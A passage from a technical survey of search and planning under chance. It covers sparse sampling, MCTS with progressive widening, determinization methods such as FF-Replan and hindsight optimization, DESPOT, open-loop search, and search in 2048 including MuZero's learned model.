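| 1 | 20 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 40 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 21, as in a full search of backgammon | 420 | 3.4 |
| 738 | 14,760 | 2.2 |
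| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 1.2 |

Five samples add about one ply in backgammon and more than three in a game with a million outcomes per move.

### Why the horizon stays exponential

Kearns and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that relies only on a simulator needs at least on the order of 2^H calls in some problems, for a slightly different horizon H = log ε / log γ. Their example is a binary tree of depth H, in which each state has two actions that lead to two new states. One leaf, picked at random beforehand, gives a reward, and every other state gives nothing. Nothing is random after this setup. The algorithm can't locate the reward until it reaches that leaf, so it has to search a large share of the leaves.

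With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, H is about 22, and 2^H is about 4 million. Search also grows exponentially with depth in a deterministic puzzle with a hidden reward, so chance is not the only cause.

The lower bound is far below the running time of sparse sampling. That running time has two factors, k^H for the actions and C^H for the samples, and the example shows only that the k^H growth can be unavoidable. For the same error of 0.1, the lower bound is 4 million, while the formulas for sparse sampling give a tree of about 10^1337 leaves. Kearns and colleagues left closing this gap as an open problem.

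The example also assumes that the program has no evaluation function or learned policy to indicate where the reward is.

### Sampling in Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends the same effort on good and bad moves, whereas MCTS concentrates on the moves that have done well. MCTS needs only one extra rule to handle chance. After choosing a move, the program draws one outcome according to its probability. If the resulting state is already in the tree, the simulation continues from there. Otherwise, the program adds the state and evaluates it. Likely outcomes come up more often, so they count for more in a move's average result. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave also describe a variant that adds all the outcomes of a chance node to the tree at once.

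The rule works well when outcomes repeat. Suppose a program runs 10,000 simulations and spends 8,000 of them on one move. If the move has 21 equally likely outcomes, each gets about 380 visits, enough to compare the replies to it. If there are a million equally likely outcomes, only about 32 of the 8,000 simulations reach a state already in the tree, and the rest stop after one ply.

Lanctot and colleagues call a game *densely stochastic* if sampling a chance node rarely gives the same outcome twice. In the extreme case, outcomes vary continuously, like a robot's exact position after a movement, and the probability of drawing the same state twice is zero. MCTS then never builds anything below the first layer of states, as *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) explains. *Monte Carlo Tree Search With Iteratively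 Refining State Abstractions* (Sokota, Ho and colleagues, 2021) points out that even tiny random variations in how a program represents states can have this effect.

A search that stops after one ply can still play well if its evaluation function is good, as TD-Gammon did. But MCTS that stops this early can no longer correct a poor rollout policy. If the robot car's engine reached a slightly different temperature in every simulation, the program would try only one action at each temperature and never learn which action is better.

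A large number of moves can also keep the tree shallow. In the video game Pommerman, four players move at once and have up to 1,296 combinations of actions. Boney, Ilin and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* with a search that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead.

### Double progressive widening

*Progressive widening* was originally a way to handle large numbers of moves. The program considers only a few moves at first and allows more as the number of visits grows. Couëtoux, Hoock and colleagues (2010) extended it to random outcomes in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees* and called the result *double progressive widening*, or DPW. After v visits to a chance node, the program may store up to

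k = C × v^α

outcomes, rounded up. Here k is a number of outcomes, not actions, and C and α are constants that the programmer tunes, with α between 0 and 1.

Each time a simulation reaches the chance node, the program does the following:

1. It calculates k from the number of visits.
2. If it has stored fewer than k outcomes, it draws a new one from the simulator and adds it to the tree, unless it is already there.
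3. Otherwise, it returns to one of the stored outcomes, choosing those that have come up more often with a higher probability.

With C = 1 and α = 0.5, the program stores 10 outcomes after 100 visits and 100 outcomes after 10,000 visits. In the second case, each stored outcome has had 100 visits on average, so the program can search the replies to it, even if the game has a million possible outcomes. The stored outcomes are a random sample that keeps growing, so an unlucky early draw matters less over time.

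The exponent α sets the balance between width and depth. Sokota and colleagues note that with C = 1 and α = 0, the program keeps the first outcome it draws and treats the game as deterministic. With α = 1, it draws a new outcome on every visit, as ordinary MCTS does.

Couëtoux and colleagues designed a problem to show why limiting only the moves is not enough. A player starts at position 0 and takes two steps, each of any length from 0 to 1, plus a random amount of up to 0.01. After each step, the player receives 70 points if the position is below 1, nothing if it is between 1 and 1.7, and 100 points if it is above 1.7. The best plan is to land just below 1 and then step past 1.7, which earns 70 + 100 = 170 points.

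DPW reached 170 points. Widening over the moves alone settled at 140, the score for staying below 1 twice, and did worse with more computing time. With the latter method, the random additions make every position after the first step new, so the search cannot learn which second step works best. If the second step is random, a first step of 0.8 earns 70 points plus an average of about 24, because the player usually lands in the gap, while a first step of 0 earns about 140. The cautious first step is better when the second step is poor, so further simulations reinforce the wrong choice.

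On a more realistic problem, managing water and other energy reserves with uncertain inflows, Couëtoux and colleagues found that DPW had "disappointingly little effect", though both kinds of widening did better than the simple planners they tested. DPW is still in use, for example in the 2025 paper *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions*.

DPW does not solve the problem of hidden information. Sunberg and Kochenderfer studied problems where the planner receives only noisy observations of the state. If observations vary continuously, each observation in the tree comes from a single simulated state, so the search plans as if the first observation will reveal the true state. It therefore assigns no value to moves that only gather information.

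### Monte Carlo *-Minimax

Lanctot and colleagues applied sparse sampling to two-player games. Their method, *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax*, draws c outcomes at each chance node, gives each a weight of 1/c, and searches the resulting tree with Star1 or Star2, the pruning methods described for backgammon. With Star2, the program must use the same sample when it probes replies and when it searches them in full, or its bounds would be invalid.

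The theory again requires very large samples. For values between −1 and 1, b moves and d plies, the total error is at most λ × d with a probability of at least

1 − (2 × c × b)^d × exp(−λ² × c / 2).

With 20 moves, three plies and λ = 0.1, it takes about 8,200 samples per chance node to guarantee with 95% probability that the total error is at most 0.3. Lanctot and colleagues therefore looked for sample sizes that worked in practice.

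They tested the method on four games:

- *Pig* is a dice game in which players roll two dice as often as they like to collect points, and the first to reach 100 wins. A single 1 ends the turn and wipes out its points, while a double 1 wipes out the player's whole score.
- *EinStein würfelt nicht!* is a race on a 5 × 5 board. Each player has six numbered pieces, and the roll of a die decides which piece may move.
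- In *Can't Stop*, players roll four dice and pair them up to climb columns. They can stop to secure their progress or roll again and risk losing it.
- In *Ra*, players draw tiles from a bag and bid for them in auctions.

Each program had 200 milliseconds per move. The researchers chose the sample sizes by holding tournaments between versions of the same program.

| Game | Sampled Expectimax | Sampled Star1 | Sampled Star2 |
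|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| EinStein würfelt nicht! | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Can't Stop | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| Ra | 5 | 5 | 2 |

These numbers are far smaller than those in the guarantee. In Can't Stop, sampled Star2 used 15 outcomes per chance node, while four dice have 126 distinct rolls. In Pig, the best sample sizes were close to the 21 distinct rolls of two dice, so sampling could save much less work.

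The sampled version of each method beat the unsampled version in all four games. The largest gain was in Can't Stop, where sampled Star2 won 85.0% of its games against unsampled Star2. In Ra, the sampled versions won roughly 60%. Each pair played 2,000 matches in Can't Stop and Ra, and 5,000 in the other two games. A match was two games with the same random seed and the players' seats swapped, so these results are unlikely to be due to luck.

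The comparison with MCTS was closer. The best sampled search was about as strong as the best version of MCTS in Pig and Ra, but weaker in EinStein würfelt nicht!. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to a poor evaluation function, which affects MCTS less because MCTS can play games out. Ordinary MCTS did better than DPW in Pig and EinStein würfelt nicht!, while DPW did better in Can't Stop and Ra. This fits the purpose of widening, which is to help when there are many possible outcomes, since EinStein würfelt nicht! has only six per roll.

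Pruning added little once the program sampled outcomes. In EinStein würfelt nicht!, sampled Expectimax, which does no pruning, slightly outperformed sampled Star1. Tracking the bounds takes time, and a chance node with few samples has little to prune.

### Accurate values and good moves in Pig

Pig has fewer than a million states, so Lanctot and colleagues could calculate the exact value of each one. They ran every search method 50 times on each of 2,470 positions from actual games. In the table below, *variance* measures how much a method's estimates differ between runs on the same position, and *bias* measures how far their average is from the true value. The mean squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias. *Regret* is the value lost by playing the chosen move instead of the best one. A win counts as 100 and a loss as −100.

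| Method | Variance | Bias | Mean squared error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 0.71 | 8.83 | 78.7 | 0.41 |
| MCTS with DPW | 5.3 | 8.61 | 79.4 | 0.96 |
| Expectimax | 0.037 | 9.56 | 91.4 | 0.56 |
| Star1 | 0.064 | 9.54 | 91.0 | 0.55 |
| Star2 | 0.008 | 9.38 | 87.9 | 0.58 |
| Sampled Expectimax | 13.0 | 9.07 | 95.3 | 0.52 |
| Sampled Star1 | 11.0 | 9.43 | 99.8 | 0.55 |
| Sampled Star2 | 14.8 | 9.09 | 97.5 | 0.56 |

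Sampling increased the variance from almost nothing to between 11 and 15, and it slightly reduced the bias, probably because the program could search deeper in the same time. The estimates became less accurate overall, but the moves did not get worse, since regret fell a little for two of the three methods and stayed the same for Star1.

All the methods misjudged positions by about 9 points, but their move choices lost only 0.4 to 1 point. As with TD-Gammon, many of the errors probably cancelled out when the methods compared moves. A program choosing a move therefore often needs less accuracy than Hoeffding's inequality guarantees.

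### Merging similar outcomes

Sokota and colleagues criticize DPW for applying the same limit to every chance node, whether or not the differences between outcomes matter. In their example, one random event leads to states that are almost identical, and a second leads to states that differ greatly. With a low α, DPW stores too few outcomes of the second event, and with a high α, it stores too many of the first.

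Their alternative, *abstraction refining*, compares each newly drawn state with the states already stored for that move. If the nearest stored state is close enough, the simulation continues from it. Otherwise, the program adds the new state. Each time a stored state is used, the program requires a closer match, so it gradually separates states it had treated as one.

In the experiments, abstraction refining could outperform DPW with the same number of simulations. But each simulation may take longer, because the program must draw a new state at every step and compare it with the stored ones. The method also needs a distance measure that reflects how differently the states should be played.

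A search can merge identical states without such a measure. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (Tran, Mai and colleagues, 2026) combines simulations that reach the same state at the same depth by different routes, much as a transposition table does in chess. It keeps states at different depths separate because a state's value depends on how many steps are left. The cool robot car, for example, is worth 3.5 with two steps left and 2 with one.

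Merging can make the tree much smaller when there are few states. On a board with 100 squares, 4 moves and 3 outcomes per move, a tree of 20 steps has 12^20, or about 4 × 10^21, leaves. If nodes with the same square and depth are merged, the tree has at most 2,100 nodes. Tran and colleagues proved that the error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N simulations, the same rate as without merging, so the advantage comes from sharing results between routes.

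On five small benchmark problems, the method did particularly well with small and moderate numbers of simulations. A second version, which also merged states across depths, was competitive on four of the problems but did worse on the fifth. Merging has little effect when simulations rarely reach the same state, and the bookkeeping still takes time, so it does not solve the problem of searching a densely stochastic game.

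Other methods also merge states that are different but equally good. *Discovering State Equivalences in UCT Search Trees By Action Pruning* (Schmöcker, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2025) examines a leading method, OGA-UCT. It treats two actions as equivalent if they give the same reward and lead to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. It merges two states if every action in one has an equivalent in the other.

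This rule is so strict that the method found almost no states to merge in noisy problems or problems with many actions. Schmöcker and colleagues explain why with a simple model that assigns each action to a group at random. With four actions in each state and 20 groups, two states satisfy the rule only about once in 6,000 cases.

IPA-UCT ignores actions that are almost certainly not the best, so two states can match even if one of them has an extra bad action. It may occasionally merge states that differ in value, but it outperformed OGA-UCT across a wide range of problems and numbers of simulations. A related option compares actions while ignoring outcomes that are much less likely than the most likely one.

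A method that works well in deterministic problems may help less in random ones. In *Grouping Nodes With Known Value Differences* (2025), the same three researchers merged states whose values differ by a known amount and corrected for the difference. Their method improved on OGA-UCT in most of the deterministic problems they tested, but in random problems it rarely did better than an existing method that tolerates small differences between states.

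Most of these methods also need the exact probabilities of the outcomes, which a simulator may not provide. *AUPO* (2025) avoids this by grouping actions according to the rewards that follow them in simulations.

Grouping states that are not equivalent introduces an error that more simulations cannot remove. *Time-critical and confidence-based abstraction dropping methods* (Schmöcker, Kampmann and Dockhorn, 2025) therefore studies ways to abandon the groups during the search. *Progressive Abstraction Refinement for Sparse Sampling* (Hostetler, Fern and Dietterich, 2015) had earlier applied a gradual version of this idea to sparse sampling. Its search starts with a few large groups, which make good use of a small number of samples, and splits them as it continues. The paper proves that, with suitable settings, this search converges to the same result as sparse sampling without groups and needs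 no more samples in the worst case.

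## Planning as if the random events were known in advance

The searches described so far keep chance nodes in the tree, even if they look at only a few outcomes of each. Other planners remove the chance nodes by replacing random events with fixed outcomes, a step known as *determinization*, and then plan as if nothing were random. This makes the search much easier, but the resulting plan may depend on knowledge that the player won't have.

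### FF-Replan

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the best-known planner of this kind. It relies on FF, a fast planner for problems without chance, and works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it converts every random action into one or more actions with certain results.
2. FF finds a sequence of these actions that leads to the goal.
3. The program carries out the sequence one action at a time and checks the state after each.
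4. If the state is not the one FF predicted, FF makes a new plan from there.

The conversion has two versions. *Single-outcome determinization* keeps only the most likely result of each action. *All-outcomes determinization* turns each possible result into a separate action. If driving carries a 15% risk of a puncture, FF can then choose between "drive and arrive safely" and "drive and get a puncture", as if the driver decided which one happens.

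With all outcomes included, each step still has b × n branches. FF searches less than expectimax because it can stop at the first path it finds to the goal, whereas expectimax has to average over every outcome.

### The competitions of 2004 and 2006

In 2004 the International Planning Competition added a track for problems with random events. A server simulated each problem, sent the planner the current state and received an action in return. Each planner had 15 minutes to attempt a problem 30 times.

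*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005), written by the organizers, reports that FF-Replan won overall. Ten planners took part, and most used methods for Markov decision processes. But 14 of the 20 problems were variants of Blocksworld, where a gripper sometimes drops a block, or Boxworld, where a delivery truck takes a wrong road 20% of the time. A planner can correct either mistake by trying again. On the other six problems, FF-Replan did worse than most of its competitors.

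The table shows how many of the 30 attempts reached the goal in five of the problems. The single-outcome version competed, and Yoon and colleagues tested the other version later. The last column gives the average that the best possible strategy would achieve.

| Problem | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 21 blocks | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Zeno Travel | 0 | 30 | 30 |
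| Tireworld, no roadside help | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 3 | 5 | 15 |

In Zeno Travel, each attempt at an action such as boarding a plane has a small chance of succeeding, for example 1 in 20, and otherwise nothing happens. The single-outcome version kept only the outcome in which nothing happens, so FF could not find a plan. With the all-outcomes version, the planner repeated each action until it succeeded.

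In Tireworld, each drive between two towns has a 15% risk of a puncture, which strands a car without a spare. FF-Replan's plans never include a puncture, so they include no detours to collect spares. The shortest route takes nine drives, and the probability of completing them all without a puncture is 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23. This matches the results of both versions of FF-Replan, which arrived 7 times in 30. The best strategy takes detours to pick up spares and arrives 57% of the time.

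Towers of Hanoise is the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a risk of losing disks. Moving two disks at once takes fewer moves but is riskier until the largest disk is in place. Always moving two disks at once succeeds with a probability of 0.8³ × 0.99 × 0.9³ = 0.37, which matches the 11 successes of the all-outcomes version. Success was the most likely result of every move, so the single-outcome version's zero successes must have another cause.

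In Exploding Blocksworld, each time the planner puts down a block that has not yet exploded, the block has a 30% chance of exploding and destroying whatever is underneath. The usual method is to unstack everything onto the table first. With seven blocks, this destroys the table 92% of the time and makes the goal unreachable. The other planners never reached the goal, so methods that took the probabilities into account did no better here.

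FF-Replan was not an official entry in the 2006 competition. *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) lists the planner FPG as the winner, with 54% of 4,050 attempts successful. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, who included Givan, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan averaged 77% over the same nine groups of problems, and the single-outcome version averaged 41%.

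A *dead end* is a state from which the goal cannot be reached. In the four groups without dead ends, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 58% for FPG. In the five groups with dead ends, it still did better, succeeding 62% of the time compared with 50%. Yoon and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's results partly to its speed on large problems and partly to some problems being easy. For instance, many of the Tireworld routes required no careful planning, and on some of the others FF-Replan avoided punctures by luck.

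### Problems where the probabilities matter

Yoon and colleagues concluded that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under chance. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out what a problem needs to be "probabilistically interesting", meaning that a planner which determinizes it loses crucial information. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal summary of their argument, gives three conditions:

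- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
- The planner's choice of action affects which path it follows.
- At some point on the way, the planner can choose between actions that may both still lead to the goal but carry different risks of a dead end.

Blocksworld fails the third condition because a dropped block can always be picked up again. A dead end also doesn't count if the only way into it is an action that can never lead to the goal. All-outcomes determinization avoids such actions, since no path to the goal contains them.

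In Little and Thiebaux's simplest interesting problem, a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen down. Someone will certainly put it back if the person calls for help. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Single-outcome determinization leaves out the fall because it is the less likely result. All-outcomes determinization includes the fall but lets the planner choose the safe descent. With either method, the planner chooses to climb down because that plan is shorter.

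A third version keeps all the outcomes and gives each a weight of −ln p, where p is its probability. The plan with the lowest total weight is then the most likely single path to the goal. Climbing down alone has a weight of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, while calling for help has a weight of 0, so this version correctly selects calling for help.

The planner can still fail when an action's probability of success is split among several paths. Suppose action A reaches the goal half the time and a dead end otherwise, while action B has three equally likely results that all lead to the goal. The most likely successful path has a negative log probability of ln 2 = 0.69 through A and ln 3 = 1.10 through B. The planner minimizes this value, so it chooses A even though B always reaches the goal.

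### Hindsight optimization

FF-Replan with all outcomes lets the planner pick its own luck. *Hindsight optimization* draws the luck at random and then reveals it to the planner. It samples K possible futures, each of which fixes the result of every random event in advance. For each possible first action a, it finds the best plan in every future and averages the results:

Q_H(a) = (1/K) × the sum over all K futures of the best total reward that any plan starting with a can earn in that future.

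Finding the best plan for a single future involves no chance, so a fast planner such as FF can do it. The program then takes the action with the highest average result across the futures, observes what happens and starts again.

On the roof, climbing down alone succeeds in about 60% of the sampled futures, while calling for help succeeds in all of them, so hindsight optimization selects calling for help. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon et al., 2008) reports that its version of the method outperformed several probabilistic planners, including FF-Replan, on many problems. It also gives examples where the method goes wrong.

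In one example, a player can either take a sure 0.7 points or call heads or tails before a coin is flipped. A correct call earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, so calling is worth 0.5 points on average and the player should take the 0.7.

In each possible future, the best plan is to enter and call the side the coin will land on, which earns 1. The average over futures is therefore 1, so hindsight optimization enters the game. When it then has to make the call, it correctly estimates both options at about 0.5, but it can no longer take the 0.7.

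Sampling more futures does not remove the error, because the error comes from maximizing before averaging. The true value is the highest average that one policy can achieve across all futures. Hindsight optimization instead picks the best plan for each future separately and then averages the results. The average of the maximums is never lower than the maximum of the averages, so with enough samples any remaining error is an overestimate.

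Hindsight optimization also undervalues information. Suppose the player could give up 0.1 in reward to see the result of the coin flip before calling it. That would raise the value of the game from 0.5 to 0.9. Hindsight optimization would not choose this option, because it already values the game at 1.

### DESPOT: one tree for all the sampled futures

The error disappears if the planner has to choose the same action in all futures it cannot yet tell apart. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) builds a planner on this idea. The planner is designed for problems where the player gets only incomplete or noisy observations of the state, but it also applies when the player sees each random outcome directly.

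DESPOT first draws K *scenarios*, each made up of a starting state and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for every step. A simulator uses the number for the current step to determine the outcome of any chance event. For the robot car from the first section, a number below 0.5 could mean that a cool engine stays cool when the car drives fast, and a higher number could mean that it becomes warm.

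The program then builds one tree for all the scenarios. Every decision node has a branch for each action. Each action has branches only for the outcomes that occur in at least one scenario that reaches that point. Scenarios with the same outcomes so far stay together, so they share the next decision.

In the coin game, the player has seen nothing that distinguishes the scenarios before making the call, so the same call applies to all of them. If K is 500, heads is right in about 250. As in sparse sampling, taking the higher of two sampled averages slightly overestimates the game's value, but the estimate averages only about 0.52, so DESPOT takes the 0.7.

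With A actions, Z outcomes and depth D, a full tree has (A × Z)^D nodes at the last level, while DESPOT's has at most A^D × K, where K is the number of scenarios. For 4 actions, 20 outcomes and a depth of 5, the full tree has 80⁵, or about 3.3 billion. With 500 scenarios, DESPOT's has at most 4⁵ × 500 = 512,000. Sparse sampling draws separate samples at every chance node, so a tree of that size would have room for only three or four samples per node.

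However, the scenarios soon spread out. If the 20 outcomes are equally likely, any sequence of two actions divides the 500 scenarios among up to 400 nodes. After three actions, nearly every scenario has a branch to itself, so the search below that point plans as if the future were known. This is the same error that hindsight optimization makes, but further from the root.

Ye and colleagues treat this as *overfitting*, which means finding a policy that suits the sampled scenarios but not others. To limit it, the program maximizes

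(average reward over the scenarios) − λ × |π|,

where |π| is the number of decisions in the policy and λ is a constant tuned for each problem. Where the policy specifies no decision, the player follows a simple default policy instead. With λ = 0.01 and no discounting, a decision that affects 250 of 500 scenarios is worth including if it improves their results by more than 0.02 points on average. A decision that affects only one scenario has to improve it by more than 5.

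### What DESPOT's guarantee requires

DESPOT's result is close to optimal only if the problem has a good policy with few decisions. For a near-optimal policy with |π| decisions, it is enough for the number of scenarios, K, to grow in proportion to |π| × ln(|π| × A × Z). The number of outcomes, Z, has little direct effect because it appears only inside the logarithm, but it can make the policy much larger. A policy that reacts differently to each of 20 outcomes over five plies has 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,421 decisions. In the worst case, the required number of scenarios grows exponentially with depth.

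Ye and colleagues prove that, with high probability, DESPOT's policy is worth at least

(1 − α)/(1 + α) × V(π) − V_max/(1 + α) × |π| × ln(K × D × A × Z)/(α × K),

minus some further error terms. V(π) is the value of any policy π chosen for comparison, V_max is again the largest possible total reward, and α is any number between 0 and 1. Rewards here are never negative. In the example with 500 scenarios, the logarithm is 12.2. Even if π earned the largest possible reward, the bound would be above zero only for policies with at most ten decisions. As with sparse sampling, the theorem shows how the work grows but doesn't explain why small samples do so well in practice.

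Each program had one second per action in the experiments. In Laser Tag, a robot chases a target using a noisy range finder that can return about 1.5 million different readings. DESPOT averaged −8.45 points with 500 scenarios, compared with −19.58 for POMCP, a version of MCTS for hidden states. In Pocman, a variant of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states, DESPOT scored 318 with only 100 scenarios, compared with 294 for POMCP.

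The default policies probably explain part of the Laser Tag result. POMCP's policy only ensured that the robot tagged a target in the same square, while DESPOT's also avoided walls and doubling back. In Pocman, both programs used the same default policy, and the difference between their results was much smaller.

### Open-loop search

Unlike DESPOT and hindsight optimization, which sample outcomes and let the plan depend on them, *open-loop search* uses plans that don't depend on outcomes. *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* (2016) defines the term as carrying out sequences of actions chosen independently of the states visited along the way. The tree branches only on actions, and each node stands for a sequence such as "left, left, jump".

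In an open-loop version of MCTS, every simulation follows actions down the tree and draws new random events at each step. A node's value is the average over all the states its action sequence has led to. With 4 actions and a depth of 5, the tree has 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves, whether each action has 20 outcomes or a million. Because simulations keep returning to the same nodes, the tree can still grow deeper in densely stochastic games, where an ordinary MCTS tree would stop deepening.

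However, the plan can't react to random events. In a second version of the coin game, the player sees the result of the flip before calling it. The player can now always call correctly, so the game is worth 1. Open-loop search has to choose "enter, heads" or "enter, tails" in advance, and each is right half the time. It therefore values the game at 0.5 and takes the 0.7 instead.

The next table gives each method's estimates with a large sample of futures, except for DESPOT, which uses 500 scenarios.

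| Option | True value | Hindsight optimization | DESPOT | Open-loop search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Call before the flip | 0.5 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Call after the flip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Apart from sampling error, open-loop search can underestimate the value of the best policy but never overestimate it. A fixed sequence of actions is a policy that ignores everything the player observes, so it can't be worth more than the best policy. Hindsight optimization can overestimate the value because it assumes that the player knows the random events in advance.

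Replanning after every action reduces the loss but does not remove it. If an open-loop planner did enter the second game, it would see the coin, replan and call it correctly, but its estimate of 0.5 keeps it from entering. The example with four two-step plans from the first section shows the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that going up leads at random to one of two states. In each state, one move earns 30 and the other earns nothing, and the right move differs between them. A fixed plan that starts by going up averages 15, so the planner goes down for 20 and never reaches the states where it could have earned 30.

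With two steps left, open-loop search also finds a tie between the robot car's two first actions, although driving fast is better.

Board games such as backgammon add a practical difficulty, because the dice determine which moves are legal and the program has to skip any branch that the current roll doesn't allow. Despite these limits, open-loop search can play well. A program called OLETS used it to win the first General Video Game AI competition in 2014. Tests on stochastic board games show more precisely how much ignoring the outcomes weakens play.

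### When the shortcuts do little harm

All these methods work well when there is little noise. If each action goes as expected 99% of the time, a plan of ten actions succeeds without changes 90% of the time. At 80% per action, that falls to 11%. *Open Loop Execution of Tree-Search Algorithms, extended version* (2018) reuses part of the old search tree after each action instead of planning again. In environments with little randomness, this performed about as well as building a new tree every time, with less computation.

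With more noise, how well hindsight optimization performs depends largely on whether its mistakes can be undone. If the player in the first coin game could still leave and take the 0.7 before making the call, hindsight optimization would enter, calculate that both calls were worth only 0.5, and leave with the 0.7, so its wrong estimate wouldn't reduce its payoff.

A planner that always reaches the goal can still score poorly if repairs carry a large penalty. One version of Tireworld lets a stranded driver call for roadside help, so there are no dead ends, and both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts. But each call deducts 100 points, as many as reaching the goal adds. Younes and colleagues calculate that taking the shortest route and calling for help after every puncture averages −29 points, while the best strategy averages almost 45.

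Replanning also has to be quick. In most of the 2006 problem groups, FF-Replan's successful attempts took at most a few seconds on average. In Blocksworld they averaged 75 seconds, because the larger problems were hard for FF even without random events. FOALP, a planner designed for problems with random events, solved every Blocksworld problem, taking about 2 seconds on average and using about half as many actions as FF-Replan.

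Backgammon is far too random for single-outcome determinization. Even a plan based on one of the most likely rolls would be wrong 17 times out of 18. Hindsight optimization would do better, because a blot left on the current move would be hit in the right share of the sampled futures. But the dice in each sampled future are fixed before the planner chooses its later moves, so on those turns it would leave blots only when the next roll was going to miss them. It would therefore overrate positions that require a player to take risks later. A learned model that predicts a single next state has a similar problem in 2048, because it cannot represent the different squares where the new tile may land.

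## 2048: searching with a learned model of chance

2048 is a single-player puzzle on a 4 × 4 board, where each tile is numbered with a power of 2. The player slides all the tiles up, down, left or right, and each tile moves as far as it can. Two equal tiles that meet merge into one tile of twice the value, and the player earns that value in points. A new tile then appears on a random empty square, and it is a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. Every slide must change the board, and the game ends when no legal slide is left. Making a 2048 tile wins the game, but the player can continue, and strong programs usually reach a 16,384 tile or higher.

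### Counting moves and tiles

After a slide, up to 15 squares can be empty, which allows 30 outcomes, but most boards have far fewer empty squares. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2022) reports the sizes of a strong program's search trees, measured over 1,000 games. These sizes imply about 3.6 legal moves per turn and about 8 outcomes per move, or four empty squares.

Suppose all four moves are legal and each leaves four squares empty. Each empty square receives a 2 with probability 0.225 and a 4 with probability 0.025. One ply leads to 4 × 8 = 32 boards, two plies to 1,024 and three plies to 32,768. If 15 squares were empty every time, the numbers would be 120, 14,400 and 1.7 million, but the board can't stay that empty.

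A program can leave out the last new tile by evaluating afterstates, the boards just after a slide. A two-ply search of the typical board then has 4 × 8 × 4 = 128 leaves, and a three-ply search has 4,096. The trees Guei measured at these depths averaged 139 and 4,384 nodes, and they grew about 32-fold with each further ply, slightly less than the 35-fold growth of an unpruned chess tree.

### How search depth changes the score

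Guei's evaluation function adds up numbers from large tables. Each table covers a group of six squares and has an entry for every combination of tiles on them. Like TD-Gammon, the program learned these numbers through temporal-difference learning and chooses moves by comparing afterstates. It scores each slide by adding the points earned to the value of the resulting afterstate, which takes at most four evaluations per move.

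The next table gives the results of Guei's best program with expectimax search. The node counts come from games by a similar network.

| Plies | Average nodes | Average score | Games with a 32,768 tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 412,785 | 30% |
| 2 | 139 | 518,027 | 50% |
| 3 | 4,384 | 563,316 | 58% |
| 4 | 139,966 | 571,386 | 60% |
| 5 | 4.4 million | 608,679 | 67% |
| 6 | – | 625,377 | 72% |

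Search mattered more than any other technique in the program. Removing it lowered the score by a third, while removing any one of the other three techniques Guei tested left the score at 574,000 points or more. Most of the gain from search came from the second and third plies. The five-ply and six-ply scores have margins of error of about 40,000 points, so the difference between them may be due to luck.

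The program searched six plies at about 2.5 moves per second on a single processor thread. At the usual growth rate, a six-ply tree would have about 140 million nodes, so the program would have had to evaluate about 350 million positions a second. No single thread could do that, so the program's transposition table must have eliminated most of those evaluations.

Search helped the weaker evaluation function more, as it did in backgammon. With four tables, the score rose 49%, from 280,123 at one ply to 417,712 at three. With eight tables, it rose 28%, from 370,194 to 475,126. Going from three plies to five added only 5% to 7% in both cases.

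Guei also tried Monte Carlo tree search with a similar evaluation function. With 4,400 simulations per move, it scored about 555,000 points, compared with 558,938 for a three-ply expectimax search of about the same size. Even with 50,000 simulations, it scored no more than about 574,000. Sampling the new tiles gave no clear advantage, probably because the program could search all of them.

The same dissertation qualifies Tesauro's point that dice help a program explore during training. In 2048, encouraging more exploration improved play, although researchers had assumed that the random tiles provided enough variety. Guei started all the table entries at high values, so the program favored positions it had rarely visited until it tried them. With eight tables and no deeper search, this raised the average score from 309,208 to 361,471 points and the share of games with a 32,768 tile from zero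 to 22%.

### MuZero's single future

All these searches use the exact rules of 2048. MuZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learns a model of the game instead and searches with that. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) summarizes the model in three functions:

- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t) turns the observations so far into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that stands for the present position.
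- r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k) takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state.
- p^k, v^k = f(s^k) returns a policy and a value for a hidden state.

The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board. Training only requires that the rewards, policies and values computed from it are accurate.

The function g returns one next state for each action, which is enough for chess and Go. In 2048, the state after "left" has to represent all eight boards that might follow. MuZero can still learn the correct average value of sliding left, but it has trouble planning the next move, because the right move depends on where the tile landed.

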